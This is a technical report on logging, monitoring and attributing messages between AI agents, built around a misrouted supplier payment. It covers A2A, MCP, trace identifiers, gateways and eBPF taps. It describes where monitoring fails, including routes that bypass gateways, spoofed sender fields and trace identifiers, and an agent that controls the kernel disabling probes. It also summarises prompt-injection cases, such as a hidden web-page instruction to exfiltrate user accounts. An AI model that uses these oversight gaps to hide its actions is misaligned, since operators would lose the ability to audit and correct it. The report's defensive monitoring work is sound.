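# Monitoring messages between AI agents and tracing where they came from

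## What agents send each other, and who can see or change it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out with tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation, where developers fix the steps beforehand. Many systems now assign several agents to one job, and these agents send one another requests, results and instructions. To tell whether an exchange has gone wrong, an operator needs a record of it and a way to examine that record. If it has gone wrong, the operator also needs to find out which agent the problem came from. Both tasks would be fairly simple if every message went straight from its author to its reader under the author's name, but many messages do not.

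Here, a "message" is any content that one agent produces and another reads, including chat, tool results, files in a shared folder and memory entries. The definition has to be this broad because agents do much of their communicating outside chat. Wibowo and Polyzos note that in some systems, a managing agent calls its workers as if they were tools. It sends the instruction in the arguments of a function call and receives the answer as the return value, so a monitor that scans only the chat log will miss both.

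A channel is the route a message takes, and a hop is one transfer from one party to the next. A message that goes from an agent to a gateway and then to a second agent makes two hops.

### How agents are connected

Messages between agents are easiest to monitor when one agent is in charge. This orchestrator (Wibowo and Polyzos call it a supervisor) splits a task into parts, hands them to subagents and assembles the answers. All communication passes through it, which makes it a natural place to check and record messages, but also a single point of failure. It is one of the likelier places for content to change, because it is itself a language model and rewrites what it receives when it merges the answers. In larger systems with several layers of supervisors, each layer may summarise for the one above, and Wibowo and Polyzos warn that information can get lost on the way up.

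Peer agents call each other directly. Any agent can influence any other, and one agent can accept another's mistake as fact. Peers that belong to different organisations need a common protocol, and the main one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. The calling agent reads a public description of the other agent, sends it a message and gets back status reports and results. The caller cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers. This makes tracing harder, because A2A does not require the remote agent to tell the caller if it consults other agents before it answers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also gives each message one of only two roles, "user" or "agent", so the role does not establish who wrote it.

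The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 according to the Agentic AI Foundation, connects an AI application to tools and data. The application opens a separate connection to each server that offers them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Ghumare distinguishes MCP, which is for using a tool, from A2A, which is for delegating work to another agent.

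A2A and MCP are often used together. An agent that accepts work over A2A will typically call MCP servers to do it, and a tool behind an MCP server may write to a database that another agent later reads. MCP is also widespread. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits, though this figure reflects developers' build systems more than the number of agents at work. MCP's rule about what servers may see protects privacy but makes investigation harder, because each server's operator holds only a fragment of the exchange and only the application at the centre has the full conversation. The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so each request stands alone and a server's operator cannot use a protocol session to tell which requests belong to the same task.

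A message queue puts software called a broker between the agents. One agent sends a message to the broker, which holds it until another agent collects it. The two agents don't need to run at the same time or know about each other. The broker is a convenient place to record messages, but the receiver may learn only which queue a message came from, not which agent sent it.

The last arrangement is a shared store, such as a folder, a database or a common memory. An agent writes an entry without addressing it to anyone, and whichever agents look there afterwards read it. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that a single agent writing bad data can simultaneously reach every agent that reads from the store. Each transfer consists of a write and a read, perhaps days apart, so a log of the writes alone doesn't show which agents read what.

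### Forwarding, rewriting and copying

An intermediary is any component or agent that receives a message and passes it on. The most important difference between intermediaries is whether they change the text.

A gateway forwards messages and applies rules or credentials on the way, but is not itself an agent. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend routing high-stakes actions through a trusted point that checks them against policy before relaying them. Even if such a gateway leaves every word of a message intact, it can destroy the evidence of who sent it, because the next party may see only the gateway's credential. The gateway may also record less than it could, because the July 2026 version of MCP lets it apply its rules from a request's headers without parsing the body.

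A rewriter changes the text of a message. It may be an agent that summarises or translates, or a filter that redacts personal data. It produces a new message that keeps some of the old content, though how much varies.

A passive tap copies messages from outside their path, so it is not an intermediary and cannot stop or change them.

Email engineers had to sort out much the same roles. The RFC Editor's *Internet Mail Architecture* (2009) separates a relay from a mediator. A relay moves a message along and adds a note of having done so. It may change the encoding, say from binary to text, but never the meaning. A mediator receives messages, reformulates them and sends them out again, as a mailing list does. The mail system treats the result as an entirely new message, and the mediator is responsible for it. The people who read it, however, still take it to come from the original author. (One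 of the document's own examples is a purchase request that passes through a series of mediators, each reviewing, modifying or approving it, which is uncomfortably close to what companies now ask of agents.)

Some email terms have a different meaning in this report. An email gateway may alter content when it needs to, but a gateway here leaves the text unchanged. In email, the "Author" composes a message and the "Originator" submits it to the mail system. The origin of an agent's message, as used here, corresponds to the Author. An email mediator tries to preserve the original author's information. A language model that summarises may be instructed to do the same, but it generates new text, so any word or digit can change.

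### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a company uses agents to pay its suppliers. Agent A reads an incoming invoice and writes "invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 22". A gateway forwards the message under its own credential, so the request appears to come from the gateway rather than from A. Agent S then summarises the day's invoices, including this one, for the payment run. Agent B reads the summary and pays EUR 4,800 to an account ending 71. The account number changed somewhere between A's message and B's payment, but the payment alone does not show who changed it.

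The most obvious explanation is that S, which handles many invoices, swapped two account numbers. But the summary may have contained 22, and B may have taken 71 from an old supplier record in its own memory. Or S may have left the account out of the summary and B looked it up, in which case no one altered a number. Someone with control of the gateway could also have edited the text in transit. It is even possible that the invoice shows 71, A misread it, and B checked the original and paid the right account.

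All of these explanations are consistent with A writing 22 and B paying 71. To choose between them, an investigator needs records of what happened between those two events and, for the last explanation, the invoice as well.

### Who sent it, who wrote it, and whether it mattered

The question "Where did that come from?" can mean at least three things, and people who investigate agents can easily answer one while believing they have answered another.

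The immediate sender is the party that passed the message directly to the recipient. For B that is S, and for S it is the gateway. A credential or a network connection is usually enough to identify the immediate sender, provided that nobody has stolen or shared the credential, but it gives little evidence of who wrote the content.

The origin of a piece of content is the agent that first produced it, so different parts of one message can have different origins. In a single summary, the invoice number and the amount may originate with A, and the account number with S. The supplier wrote the invoice, but tracing messages between agents leads back only as far as A. Checking whether the invoice is genuine requires a separate inquiry.

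Another thing to trace is influence, meaning whose content made a difference to the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do, distinguishes several relations that people tend to blur in ordinary speech. They apply to the payment as follows.

- B *used* the summary if B read it. The software that runs B can log this directly.
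- The summary *derives* from A's message if S produced its text by transforming A's. This is a matter of where the content came from, and the transformation may be a bad one.
- The payment *depends on* the summary if B would have acted differently without it.
- A's message *supports* a payment to the account ending 22, in the sense of giving a reason for it. Nothing in the message supports a payment to 71.

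A record can cause an action without justifying it, and the reverse can also happen. For example, an old supplier record in B's memory might be the whole cause of the payment but no justification for it.

They also rest on evidence of different strength. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software logs as it runs, links that a person or a model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares. They rank declared links weakest, because a model may cite a passage it never used or act on a memory it never mentions. If B explains that it paid 71 "as stated in the summary", that explanation is only a lead. A log can show that a subagent produced a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it".

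Showing dependence requires an experiment. In the payment case, the investigator would change the account in the summary to 22, restart B from the same state and see which account it pays, repeating the run several times because a model's output can vary. If B keeps paying 71, the summary did not determine its choice. This test works only if the operator can restore B's model, memory and tools to what they were at the time, which is difficult in a live system. Many investigators will be able to establish only origin, and they should say so when they assign blame.

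### Monitoring and attribution

Monitoring means examining messages for problems and raising alerts. The monitor can be a program, a model or a person. Attribution means linking a message, or part of one, to its origin. Both use the same records, but keeping records is not enough for either. Microsoft's *Observability* (2025), a short guide for builders of multi-agent systems, includes message flows between agents in its list of things to capture, and treats judging that data as separate work, which it calls evaluation.

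A monitor that compared the payment with A's message would flag the mismatch between 71 and 22 immediately, without identifying where the 71 came from. An investigator might establish that S wrote 71 and still not know that it was an error, since suppliers do change banks. An alert is most useful before B pays, but only something in the path, such as a gateway, can hold the payment back at that point. Attribution mostly happens afterwards and depends on records that somebody decided to keep before anyone knew they would be needed.

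Which records exist depends in turn on where the messages were observed. In the payment example, no single observer can see everything. The gateway's operator comes close to knowing who sent what but can't see what S did with it. The operator of S has the text before and after the summary but may not know that A wrote the original.

| Observation point | What an observer there can record | What stays out of view |
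|---|---|---|
| Sender (agent A) | The invoice as A read it; the message as A wrote it | Everything after the message leaves A |
| Gateway | A's credential on the way in and the gateway's own on the way out; the text, if the operator keeps it | What A read; what S does with the text |
| Rewriter (agent S) | The text that reached S; other material S had at hand; the finished summary | A's identity, if only the gateway's credential came through; what B does next |
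| Network (passive tap) | Time, size and endpoints of each hop on the tapped route; the text only if the tap's operator can read the traffic unencrypted | What happens inside any agent; hops that take another route |
| Receiver (agent B) | The summary; B's own memory and tool results; the payment order | A's original wording, unless S passed it on |

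## Recording messages at a gateway, queue or orchestrator

In the payment example, agent A reads the invoices and agent S summarises them. The gateway between them is a convenient place to keep a log, because every message on that route passes through it and the log doesn't depend on what either model reports.

### One message through a recording gateway

A's software sends the gateway a request that contains "invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 22". The gateway records the time and checks A's credential. It logs the identity that the credential establishes, and keeps any name A gives itself in a separate field. If the check fails, the gateway should still log the attempt, since a rejected message may be the first sign of an intruder.

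The gateway then checks the request for a trace identifier, a value that travels with a task through every hop so that an investigator can join the separate records later. If the request has one, the gateway copies it into the log and passes it on. If not, the gateway creates one. Dapr, a program that relays requests between services, does this, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. The log should show whether the gateway received the identifier or created it, because if the gateway created it halfway through a task, any earlier records are under a different identifier or don't exist.

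The gateway stores the text as it arrived, before applying its rules. It then forwards the message to S, usually under its own credential (a later section covers how this affects the sender's identity), and stores the text as it left. S's reply goes through the same steps in the opposite direction.

A gateway is supposed to pass text on unchanged, and storing both the incoming and outgoing copies lets an investigator check whether it did. If the log holds only the outgoing text, with an account number ending in 71, the investigator can't tell whether A wrote 71 or something at the gateway changed the number. If the log holds only the incoming text, with a number ending in 22, the investigator can clear A but doesn't know what S received. If both copies end in 22, the investigator can clear both A and the gateway, at least of accidental changes. Someone who controls the gateway may also be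 able to edit its log, so it helps to compare the log with S's own record of what arrived and to protect stored logs, as a later section explains.

The messages need little storage. A million 4-kilobyte messages a day take up 8 gigabytes if the gateway keeps both copies of each in full. When the copies match, the gateway can keep the text once with a hash of each version (a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the text changes), which reduces the total to about 4 gigabytes.

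A queue's broker can keep the same kind of log, but the log needs an entry for each delivery as well as one for the message's arrival. The broker may deliver one message to several agents, or deliver it to the same agent again after a failed attempt. An investigator who finds two payments needs to know whether they came from two messages or from one message delivered twice.

An orchestrator's log can contain more than a gateway's or a queue's, because the orchestrator's software can record which task each message belongs to and what the orchestrator had read before it wrote an instruction. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, identifies a trade-off between logging inside an agent's own software and logging at a boundary such as a gateway. Logging inside the software captures a lot of context but depends on the software to expose it.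 Logging at a boundary also captures activity outside that software, but someone then has to work out which agent's activity each exchange was part of. Only a few of the 16 logging methods the survey compares combine the two.

### What a record should contain

To reconstruct both the route and the content of a message, an investigator needs the following:

- the time, and the component that wrote the record
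- the sender's identity according to its credential, the name the sender gave itself, and the recipient
- an identifier for the message and another for the task
- the identifier of the step that led to the message, and of every other message that went into it
- the operation, such as the name of the tool, and whether it succeeded
- the text as it arrived and as it left

The two main protocols supply only part of this. The current version of A2A is 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, according to Ghumare. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires each message to have a `messageId`, which the sender creates. A message can also have a `taskId`, which the agent doing the work generates. If that agent hands part of the job to another agent over A2A, the other agent generates a new one. Task identifiers are therefore useful for linking messages between two agents, but not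 for following a job down a longer chain. The message format has no field for the sender's name, the recipient or the time.

A gateway that stores only A2A's "messages" will also miss most of the results. Under the specification, agents should use messages for conversation and return results as artifacts, which are separate objects for documents and data. An investigator can't rely on the remote agent's task history to fill the gap, because that agent decides which messages to keep.

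The July 2026 version of MCP requires an `id` on every request, which the response repeats (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). The `id` serves only to match a response to its request. It has to differ only from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a later request can reuse an `id` once the earlier one has been answered. Clients can give their name and version in a `clientInfo` field, but the protocol doesn't verify either.

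The headers of an MCP request include the tool's name, but the tool's arguments and the trace identifier are in the body. A gateway that reads only the headers could therefore log that an agent had called a payment tool but miss the account number and the task the call belonged to.

Developers can fill some of these gaps with OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for producing and collecting logs and traces. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and its own identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 separates calls to a remote agent from calls that run inside the same framework. This helps an investigator because only the remote calls could have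 passed through a gateway. The conventions still have "Development" status, and OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools not to change which version of the conventions their tools use by default, so one company's logs may contain several versions.

A more serious limitation is that the conventions make recording the text of prompts and responses opt-in, according to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software. With default settings, the trace of a payment could include a span for every agent, with durations and token counts, but no account numbers.

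| What an investigator needs | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | `messageId`, required; the sender sets it | `id` on requests; later requests can reuse it | Span identifier |
| Task identifier | `taskId`, optional; covers one pair of agents | None, apart from an optional trace identifier | Trace identifier; conversation identifier where the software has one |
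| Sender | Role only ("user" or "agent") | `clientInfo`, optional and unverified | Agent's name, as the application sets it |
| Step that led to the message | Trace context in HTTP headers, recommended | `traceparent` in the request's metadata, optional | Parent span |
| Other inputs | `referenceTaskIds`, optional; lists tasks, not messages | No reserved field | Links to other spans |
| Text | In messages and artifacts | In the request and its result | Opt-in |

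### How a trace identifier works

All three use the same format for trace identifiers. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. W3C's *Trace Context* gives this example:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The opening 00 is the format version. The 32 characters after it are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole task. The next 16 are the parent identifier, which changes at every hop. The final 01 means the sender expects the receiver to record this trace.

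When A sends its message, A's software creates a span, a1, and puts a1 in the header as the parent identifier. The gateway creates its own span, g1, and records a1 as its parent. Before forwarding the message, it replaces a1 in the header with g1, so S will record g1 as the parent of whatever S does next. If the gateway had sent the message to two agents, both would have recorded g1. Each span has at most one parent but can have many children, so the spans form a tree. An investigator can start at any span and follow the parents back to the start of the task, which gives the order of events even when the clocks on different machines disagree.

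Two unrelated tasks are very unlikely to get the same trace identifier. W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of a later version, recommends at least seven random bytes, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values. Among a million traces, the chance that any two coincide would be about 7 in a million. Formatting errors are a more likely problem. A receiver must ignore the whole header if the trace identifier contains a disallowed character, so a small bug in one agent's software can break the chain.

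### Messages with several inputs

A tree can't represent what S does, because S's span can have only one parent. Suppose S summarises 40 invoices, and the message about each one arrived with its own trace. If S's software picks the message about invoice 114 as the parent, the other 39 aren't connected to the summary. If it starts a new trace for the payment run, none of the 40 are.

OpenTelemetry handles this with span links, which point from one span to another in the same trace or a different one. A span can have many links, and S's span needs one for every message S read, because nobody knows in advance which invoice will be in question. A link to that invoice alone could also miss the source of the error. If S swapped two account numbers, the 71 came from a different invoice, and that is the record the investigator most needs to find.

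These links show which messages S's software gave to the model, but not which words of the summary came from which message. Tracing the words requires lineage records, which are covered later with rewriting.

### The payment as four records

Suppose A, the gateway, S and B each kept a record with the text in and out. (The identifiers are shortened here.)

| Recorded by | Trace | Span | Parent | Links | Text in | Text out |
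|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | T1 | a1 | none | none | Invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 22 | "invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 22" |
| Gateway | T1 | g1 | a1 | none | Same as A's text out | Same as A's text out |
| Agent S | T2 | s1 | none | g1 and 39 others | The gateway's text out, and 39 other messages | Summary, with account ending 71 for invoice 114 |
| Agent B | T2 | b1 | s1 | none | S's summary | Payment order, EUR 4,800 to account ending 71 |

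An investigator would start from the payment order and work backwards. The parent of B's span is s1, which leads to S. S's span has no parent, but one of its links leads to g1 in the other trace, and g1's parent is a1. A search for trace T2 alone would have returned only the records of S and B, so the chain of messages would have seemed to begin with the summary.

With the records in order, the investigator can compare the text. Each party received what the previous one sent, and only S received 22 and sent 71. A read the invoice correctly and the gateway changed nothing. B might have had an old supplier record with the same number, but the investigator doesn't need to assume that B used it.

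The reason S wrote 71 is still unknown, and the next step is to check the 39 other links. If invoice 115 has an account ending 71, S probably mixed up the two. If one of the messages is a notice that the supplier has changed banks, S may have been right.

Only one of these four records came from the gateway. With that record alone, the investigator could have shown only that A sent 22 and that the gateway passed on 22.

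### Keeping only a sample

To limit cost, companies often keep records of only some tasks. A message's records are much more likely to be complete if the first hop decides whether to keep them and the later hops follow. Suppose a message makes five hops and each hop keeps 10% of its records. The chance that all five records of a given message survive is one in 10 if the later hops follow the first, but 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, if every hop decides independently.

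Out of a million messages, both methods store about 500,000 records on average, but independent decisions leave about 10 complete chains and a shared decision leaves about 100,000. Independent sampling can also look better than it is, because about 41% of messages (1 − 0.9⁵) will have at least one record.

The last two characters of the `traceparent` header carry the shared sampling decision, but later services can override it, according to the web reference http.dev. If one of the five hops ignores the first hop's decision and samples 10% independently, complete chains fall to one in 100.

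The same thing happens when S starts a new trace for its summary. If S's software decides separately whether to keep that trace, with a 10% chance of keeping it, the records of an invoice and its payment are both kept only once in 100 times. S could instead keep its trace whenever the trace of any input was kept. With 40 inputs, though, S would keep more than 98% of its summary traces, so it might as well keep them all.

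Even when every hop supports tracing, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing the one payment that went wrong. Some systems hold every record until the task ends and then keep the ones with errors. This catches crashes and timeouts but would miss a payment to the wrong account, which looks like a success. AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* recommends recording all security-critical operations and sampling only routine, high-volume ones. Payments clearly belong in the first group. The guidance gives no measurements of how either approach affects speed or storage.

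### Where the chain breaks

An agent's software often doesn't pass the identifier on. MCP makes the trace fields optional, and A2A's guidance for enterprises only recommends them. MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, according to *MCP Tracing*, in the documentation for the tracing product Langfuse. Support in developers' kits is uneven, so installing the latest version of a kit doesn't guarantee joined records. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds the trace identifier to outgoing MCP calls, but its server-side add-on covers only servers running in the same process. The official MCP kit for Ruby hands the trace fields to the application unchanged and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

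A difference in field names would break a trace. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) normally requires a prefix on the names of its own metadata fields, but there is an exception for `traceparent`. The exception was made because some developers might otherwise add the prefix and others might not, and their records would no longer match.

Identifiers are more reliable for tracing when the software carries them than when the model does. Since MCP dropped sessions, a server can keep track of information between calls by issuing a "handle", which the model passes back as an argument in its next call. Model Context Protocol describes the model's ability to see the handle and carry it between tools as an advantage. For an investigator this is a weakness, because the model can omit the handle or use the wrong one. Trace identifiers are safer because the software attaches them to the request.

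A queue often breaks a trace even when both agents have tracing switched on, because the receiving agent starts a new trace when it collects a message. AWS recommends that the application create a correlation identifier at the start of a task and put it in each queued message's attributes, next to the trace identifier. Software from AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project, does something similar for A2A. According to Outshift by Cisco, the software creates a span for each message an agent sends and carries a session identifier in the headers.

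The drawback of such identifiers is that every team can invent its own. Developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, found that each tool for viewing their agents' activity had to decode the project's custom tags separately. One release introduced a tag that none of the existing tools could read. The proposed fix was to switch to OpenTelemetry's standard conversation identifier.

Shared memory is harder still, because an agent may read an entry days after the task that wrote it has ended. The software that writes the entry has to save the task's trace and span identifiers with it, and the software that reads it has to link back to them. If B had taken account 71 from an old supplier record without these identifiers, the investigation would end at that record. An agent that updates an entry should keep the old version and its identifiers, or the investigation will end there too.

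Chains also break between companies. Aion designed its tracing extension for A2A to work in one direction. The caller sends its trace identifier to the remote agent, but the remote agent should not put trace data in its answer. Instead, each side writes to a shared logging system. Two companies without one would have to exchange their logs afterwards.

Some messages never reach the gateway. An application can run an MCP server as a process on the same machine and talk to it directly, without any network traffic that a gateway could record. Agents can leave files for one another in a shared folder. In A2A, a remote agent can report progress by calling a web address that the client gave it, and unless that address is behind the gateway, the gateway will record the request but not the result. Ghumare warns that A2A calls wait by default until the task finishes or needs input, and that this often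 causes timeouts at gateways. The gateway may then record a failure for a long task that the remote agent went on to complete.

An operator can estimate how much a gateway misses by comparing its log with those of the receiving agents:

coverage = messages in the receivers' logs that also appear in the gateway's log ÷ all messages in the receivers' logs

If B and its neighbours logged 1,000 messages and the gateway has 930 of them, coverage is 93%, and the other 70 show which routes bypass it. Messages that neither side logged aren't counted, so true coverage may be lower. There is some reason to expect gaps, since Wang and colleagues found in their survey of agent logs that existing methods record what happens inside an agent far more consistently than what passes between agents.

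A complete log can still be wrong about who sent a message, because senders fill in many of the fields themselves. Any client can put another program's name in `clientInfo`, and MCP's specification advises against using that field for security decisions. An A2A sender chooses its own `messageId` and could reuse an existing one. The caller also supplies the `traceparent` header, so an agent that has seen another task's trace identifier could copy it into its own request and make the request appear in the log as part of that task. When a message arrives from outside the company, the gateway can guard against this by starting a new trace and keeping the caller's identifier as a link, which records the claimed connection without treating it as verified.

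## Observing messages with passive taps

A gateway can log only the messages that pass through it, and the sender chooses some of what it logs. A passive tap, which copies messages without sitting in their path, gives the operator a second record to compare with the gateway's. The tap requires no changes to the agents, and its record doesn't depend on what they report about themselves. Logs under an agent's control "can be incomplete, disabled, or modified", according to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for a tap described below.

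The main drawback is that a tap can't hold back a payment order with the wrong account number. A tap failure is also harder to notice than a gateway failure. Somebody complains when a broken gateway stops messages from arriving, but the agents carry on working when a tap breaks, and the messages it misses go unrecorded. An operator can detect a broken tap by sending a harmless test message every minute and checking that the tap recorded it.

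### Copied network traffic

A network switch can send a copy of every packet to a second port, where a program stores it. This doesn't delay the agents, because the original packets don't wait for the copies. Each stored packet has a time, a size, a source and a destination, but its contents are usually encrypted.

Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship for TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic:

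size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

C is a small constant. Someone investigating the payment could not use a network tap to tell the correct message from the altered one, because "account ending 22" and "account ending 71" are the same length.

Even when messages are encrypted, their sizes and timing can show what kind of work agents are doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic between teams of agents and their language model, then trained a classifier to tell which of ten kinds of task a team was working on. It was right about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% when all the agents could talk to each other and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.

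The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers gave the classifier labelled examples of all ten tasks and the start and end of each run. When they trained it on one way of connecting the agents and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or looked for conversations about one sensitive topic and estimated how well their classifiers would work if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. For 17 of 28 models, the classifiers could avoid false alarms, but they then found only 5–20% of the target conversations. Such methods might alert a company that its payment agent has started doing something unusual, but they can't recover an account number from its messages.

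To read encrypted messages, the tap's operator must get the keys for each connection from one of its two ends. A proxy can instead decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but it sits in the path, so it is not a passive tap.

A network tap may also be unable to tell agents apart. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that a tap doesn't record which program on a machine opened a connection. Two agents on one server can therefore look like a single sender. A tap also records nothing when an agent uses a model on its own machine.

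### Reading text before encryption

A message is readable just before the sending agent encrypts it and just after the receiving agent decrypts it. On Linux, an administrator can copy the text at those moments with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks that each program is safe before running it.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tap of this kind, also called AgentSight, which collects two streams of data. One probe copies text from `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions a common encryption library uses to send and receive data. Models often stream their answers in fragments, which AgentSight reassembles. Other probes record what the agent does on the machine, such as starting programs, opening files and making network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from all processes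 except the agent and those it started, directly or indirectly.

AgentSight then tries to match each model response to the events it led to. Suppose agent S's model responds with an instruction to save the summary as `payrun.txt`, and a process then opens a file. AgentSight checks whether S or one of its descendants opened it, whether this happened within a window of 100–500 milliseconds after the response, and whether the file name matches the one in the response. It passes the linked events to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and gives a confidence score.

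Unlike copying packets, AgentSight slows the agents slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of AgentSight on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code, where the overheads were 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, again averaging 2.9%. An overhead of a few per cent therefore seems realistic for a single coding agent, but neither test covered many agents under heavy load.

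There is less evidence on how accurate the matching is. In one case study, a web page contained a hidden instruction for the agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and condensed 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another, AgentSight followed six coding agents working as a team and showed that they were delaying each other by competing for locked files, which an ordinary chat log might not have shown. However, Zheng and colleagues didn't count missed or false matches. Even a correct match shows only that an event followed a response and resembled it, not that the event depended on the response.

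The time window is the weakest part of the method. If A leaves a file in a shared folder and S reads it the next day, AgentSight cannot connect the two. AgentLoupe solves this by giving each new prompt a number, which passes to any process the agent starts and any file those processes write. A process that opens the file also receives the number, however much later it does so. In a test by Bao and colleagues, one session of an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file, and an unrelated session later read and obeyed it. AgentLoupe traced the instruction back to the first session.

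This increased the overhead to between 4.5% and 8%. Bao and colleagues report two case studies and haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. In the payment example, labels could show that S opened A's file, but not whether S took anything from it.

Kernel taps can also miss traffic. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js include their own copy of the encryption library, so a tap that watches only the system's shared copy records nothing from them. AgentSight can locate the library inside such programs, according to eunomia-bpf, but it can't trace the code editor Cursor with eBPF. Its probes also need administrator rights. The approach assumes that the kernel is trustworthy, since an agent that gained control of the kernel could switch the probes off. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a similar tool, states this assumption explicitly.

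Kernel observation can also map which services call each other when the applications produce no traces. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, switched off tracing in three test applications and used an eBPF tool from OpenTelemetry instead. In two of the applications, the tool gathered enough data to model all seven operations studied. It wasn't purely passive, because it also passed trace data along with requests. Such a map shows that one service calls another, but Krasnovsky cautions that observed calls don't establish which request caused which.

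### Events published by the runtime

The runtime is the software that runs an agent's code. Some runtimes publish an event whenever an agent receives a message, calls a tool or changes its stored data, and an observer can subscribe to these events without interfering with the messages. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of monitoring, because the runtime handles the messages in readable form.

An event may not include the message, however. Cloudflare's *Diagnostics channels* describes the events that agents on its platform publish. Each has a type, the agent's name and a time in milliseconds. But the events for an incoming chat message and a completed response have empty payloads, and the event for a call to an agent's method gives the method's name but not its arguments. If S and B ran on this platform, the default stream could show that B called its payment method but not which account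 it paid.

Such a stream is also less independent than the other taps, because Cloudflare lets developers replace the event system or switch it off with one line in the agent's code. The stream is useful for checking what a model claims to have done, but unreliable if the developer wants to hide something.

A runtime that controls every action can record much more. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such runtime. Before it contacts an outside service, it records what the agent intends to do, then adds the outcome afterward. If the system crashes in between, the outcome remains "unknown". For a payment, this is better than logging a failure when the money may already have been sent. But the record covers only actions that go through the runtime, and anyone with direct access to the runtime's database can alter the record.

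### Matching a tap's records to a gateway's log

A tap is most useful when an investigator can match its records to the gateway's. If the tap captured readable text, the trace identifier in each message may be enough. On an encrypted connection, the investigator can use network addresses, port numbers and the counters that keep data in order in TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic. *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such matching as highly accurate because the combination is practically unique. It works only if the gateway also logs these details, and only within one connection. The details can't link the message the gateway receives from A to the one it forwards to S, because the two travel on separate connections.

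If there is no shared identifier but both records contain the text, the investigator can compare hashes of the text. Both sides must first put the text in the same form, because compression or a different order of fields changes the hash even when the meaning is the same. Short messages such as "done" recur often, and each copy has the same hash, so the investigator also needs the times. Deleting records with matching hashes as duplicates is risky, because two identical payment orders could be one order that the tap captured twice or two separate payments.

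Matching by time alone is the last resort, and it depends heavily on the clocks. Suppose the gateway handles a million messages a day, or about 11.6 a second, and its clock and the tap's may differ by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction. The investigator has to consider every message in a window of 100 milliseconds:

expected number of other messages = messages per second × length of window = 11.6 × 0.1 ≈ 1.2

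If messages arrive at random, only about 31% will be alone in the window. This rises to about 98% if the clocks agree to within 1 millisecond. The investigator can easily correct a constant clock error by finding some messages that match by hash, measuring their typical time difference and subtracting it from the rest.

Message times can also help link the messages that enter a component with those that leave it. Phan and colleagues' method first estimates the average delay. It can do this without knowing which messages belong together, because the average delay equals the average departure time minus the average arrival time. It then discards pairs whose delay is more than four times the average and learns the usual pattern of delays from the clearest cases. Finally, it scores the remaining pairs and assigns the least ambiguous ones first.

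In tests on a simulated hotel-booking service, this method linked 98% of requests correctly when 250–500 were in progress at once. Above 1,000, accuracy fell to just over 90% in one part of the service and 88% in another. Most of the remaining errors came from requests with almost identical timing, which no algorithm could separate by timing alone. The method also requires knowing which calls each incoming request triggers. That is a reasonable requirement for a booking service but not for agent S, which may collect 40 invoices over a day and send one summary.

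A tap that loses packets can record incomplete messages or miss whole ones. A 4-kilobyte message takes about three packets, so if the tap loses one packet in 1,000 at random, about 0.3% of messages will be incomplete, or 3,000 of the million. Their hashes won't match the gateway's even though nobody changed the text. A good tap therefore marks incomplete messages, as AgentLoupe does. Losing a whole message can be worse. If the investigator pairs messages in the two records by their order, a single loss makes every later pair wrong.

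### A tap on each side of agent S

In the payment example, if the company taps the network on each side of S but can't decrypt the traffic, it can tell when S received a message from the gateway and when S sent one to B. If the tap covers all of B's connections, the company can also tell whether B contacted anything else before paying, such as a supplier database. The company can't tell where the account number changed from 22 to 71.

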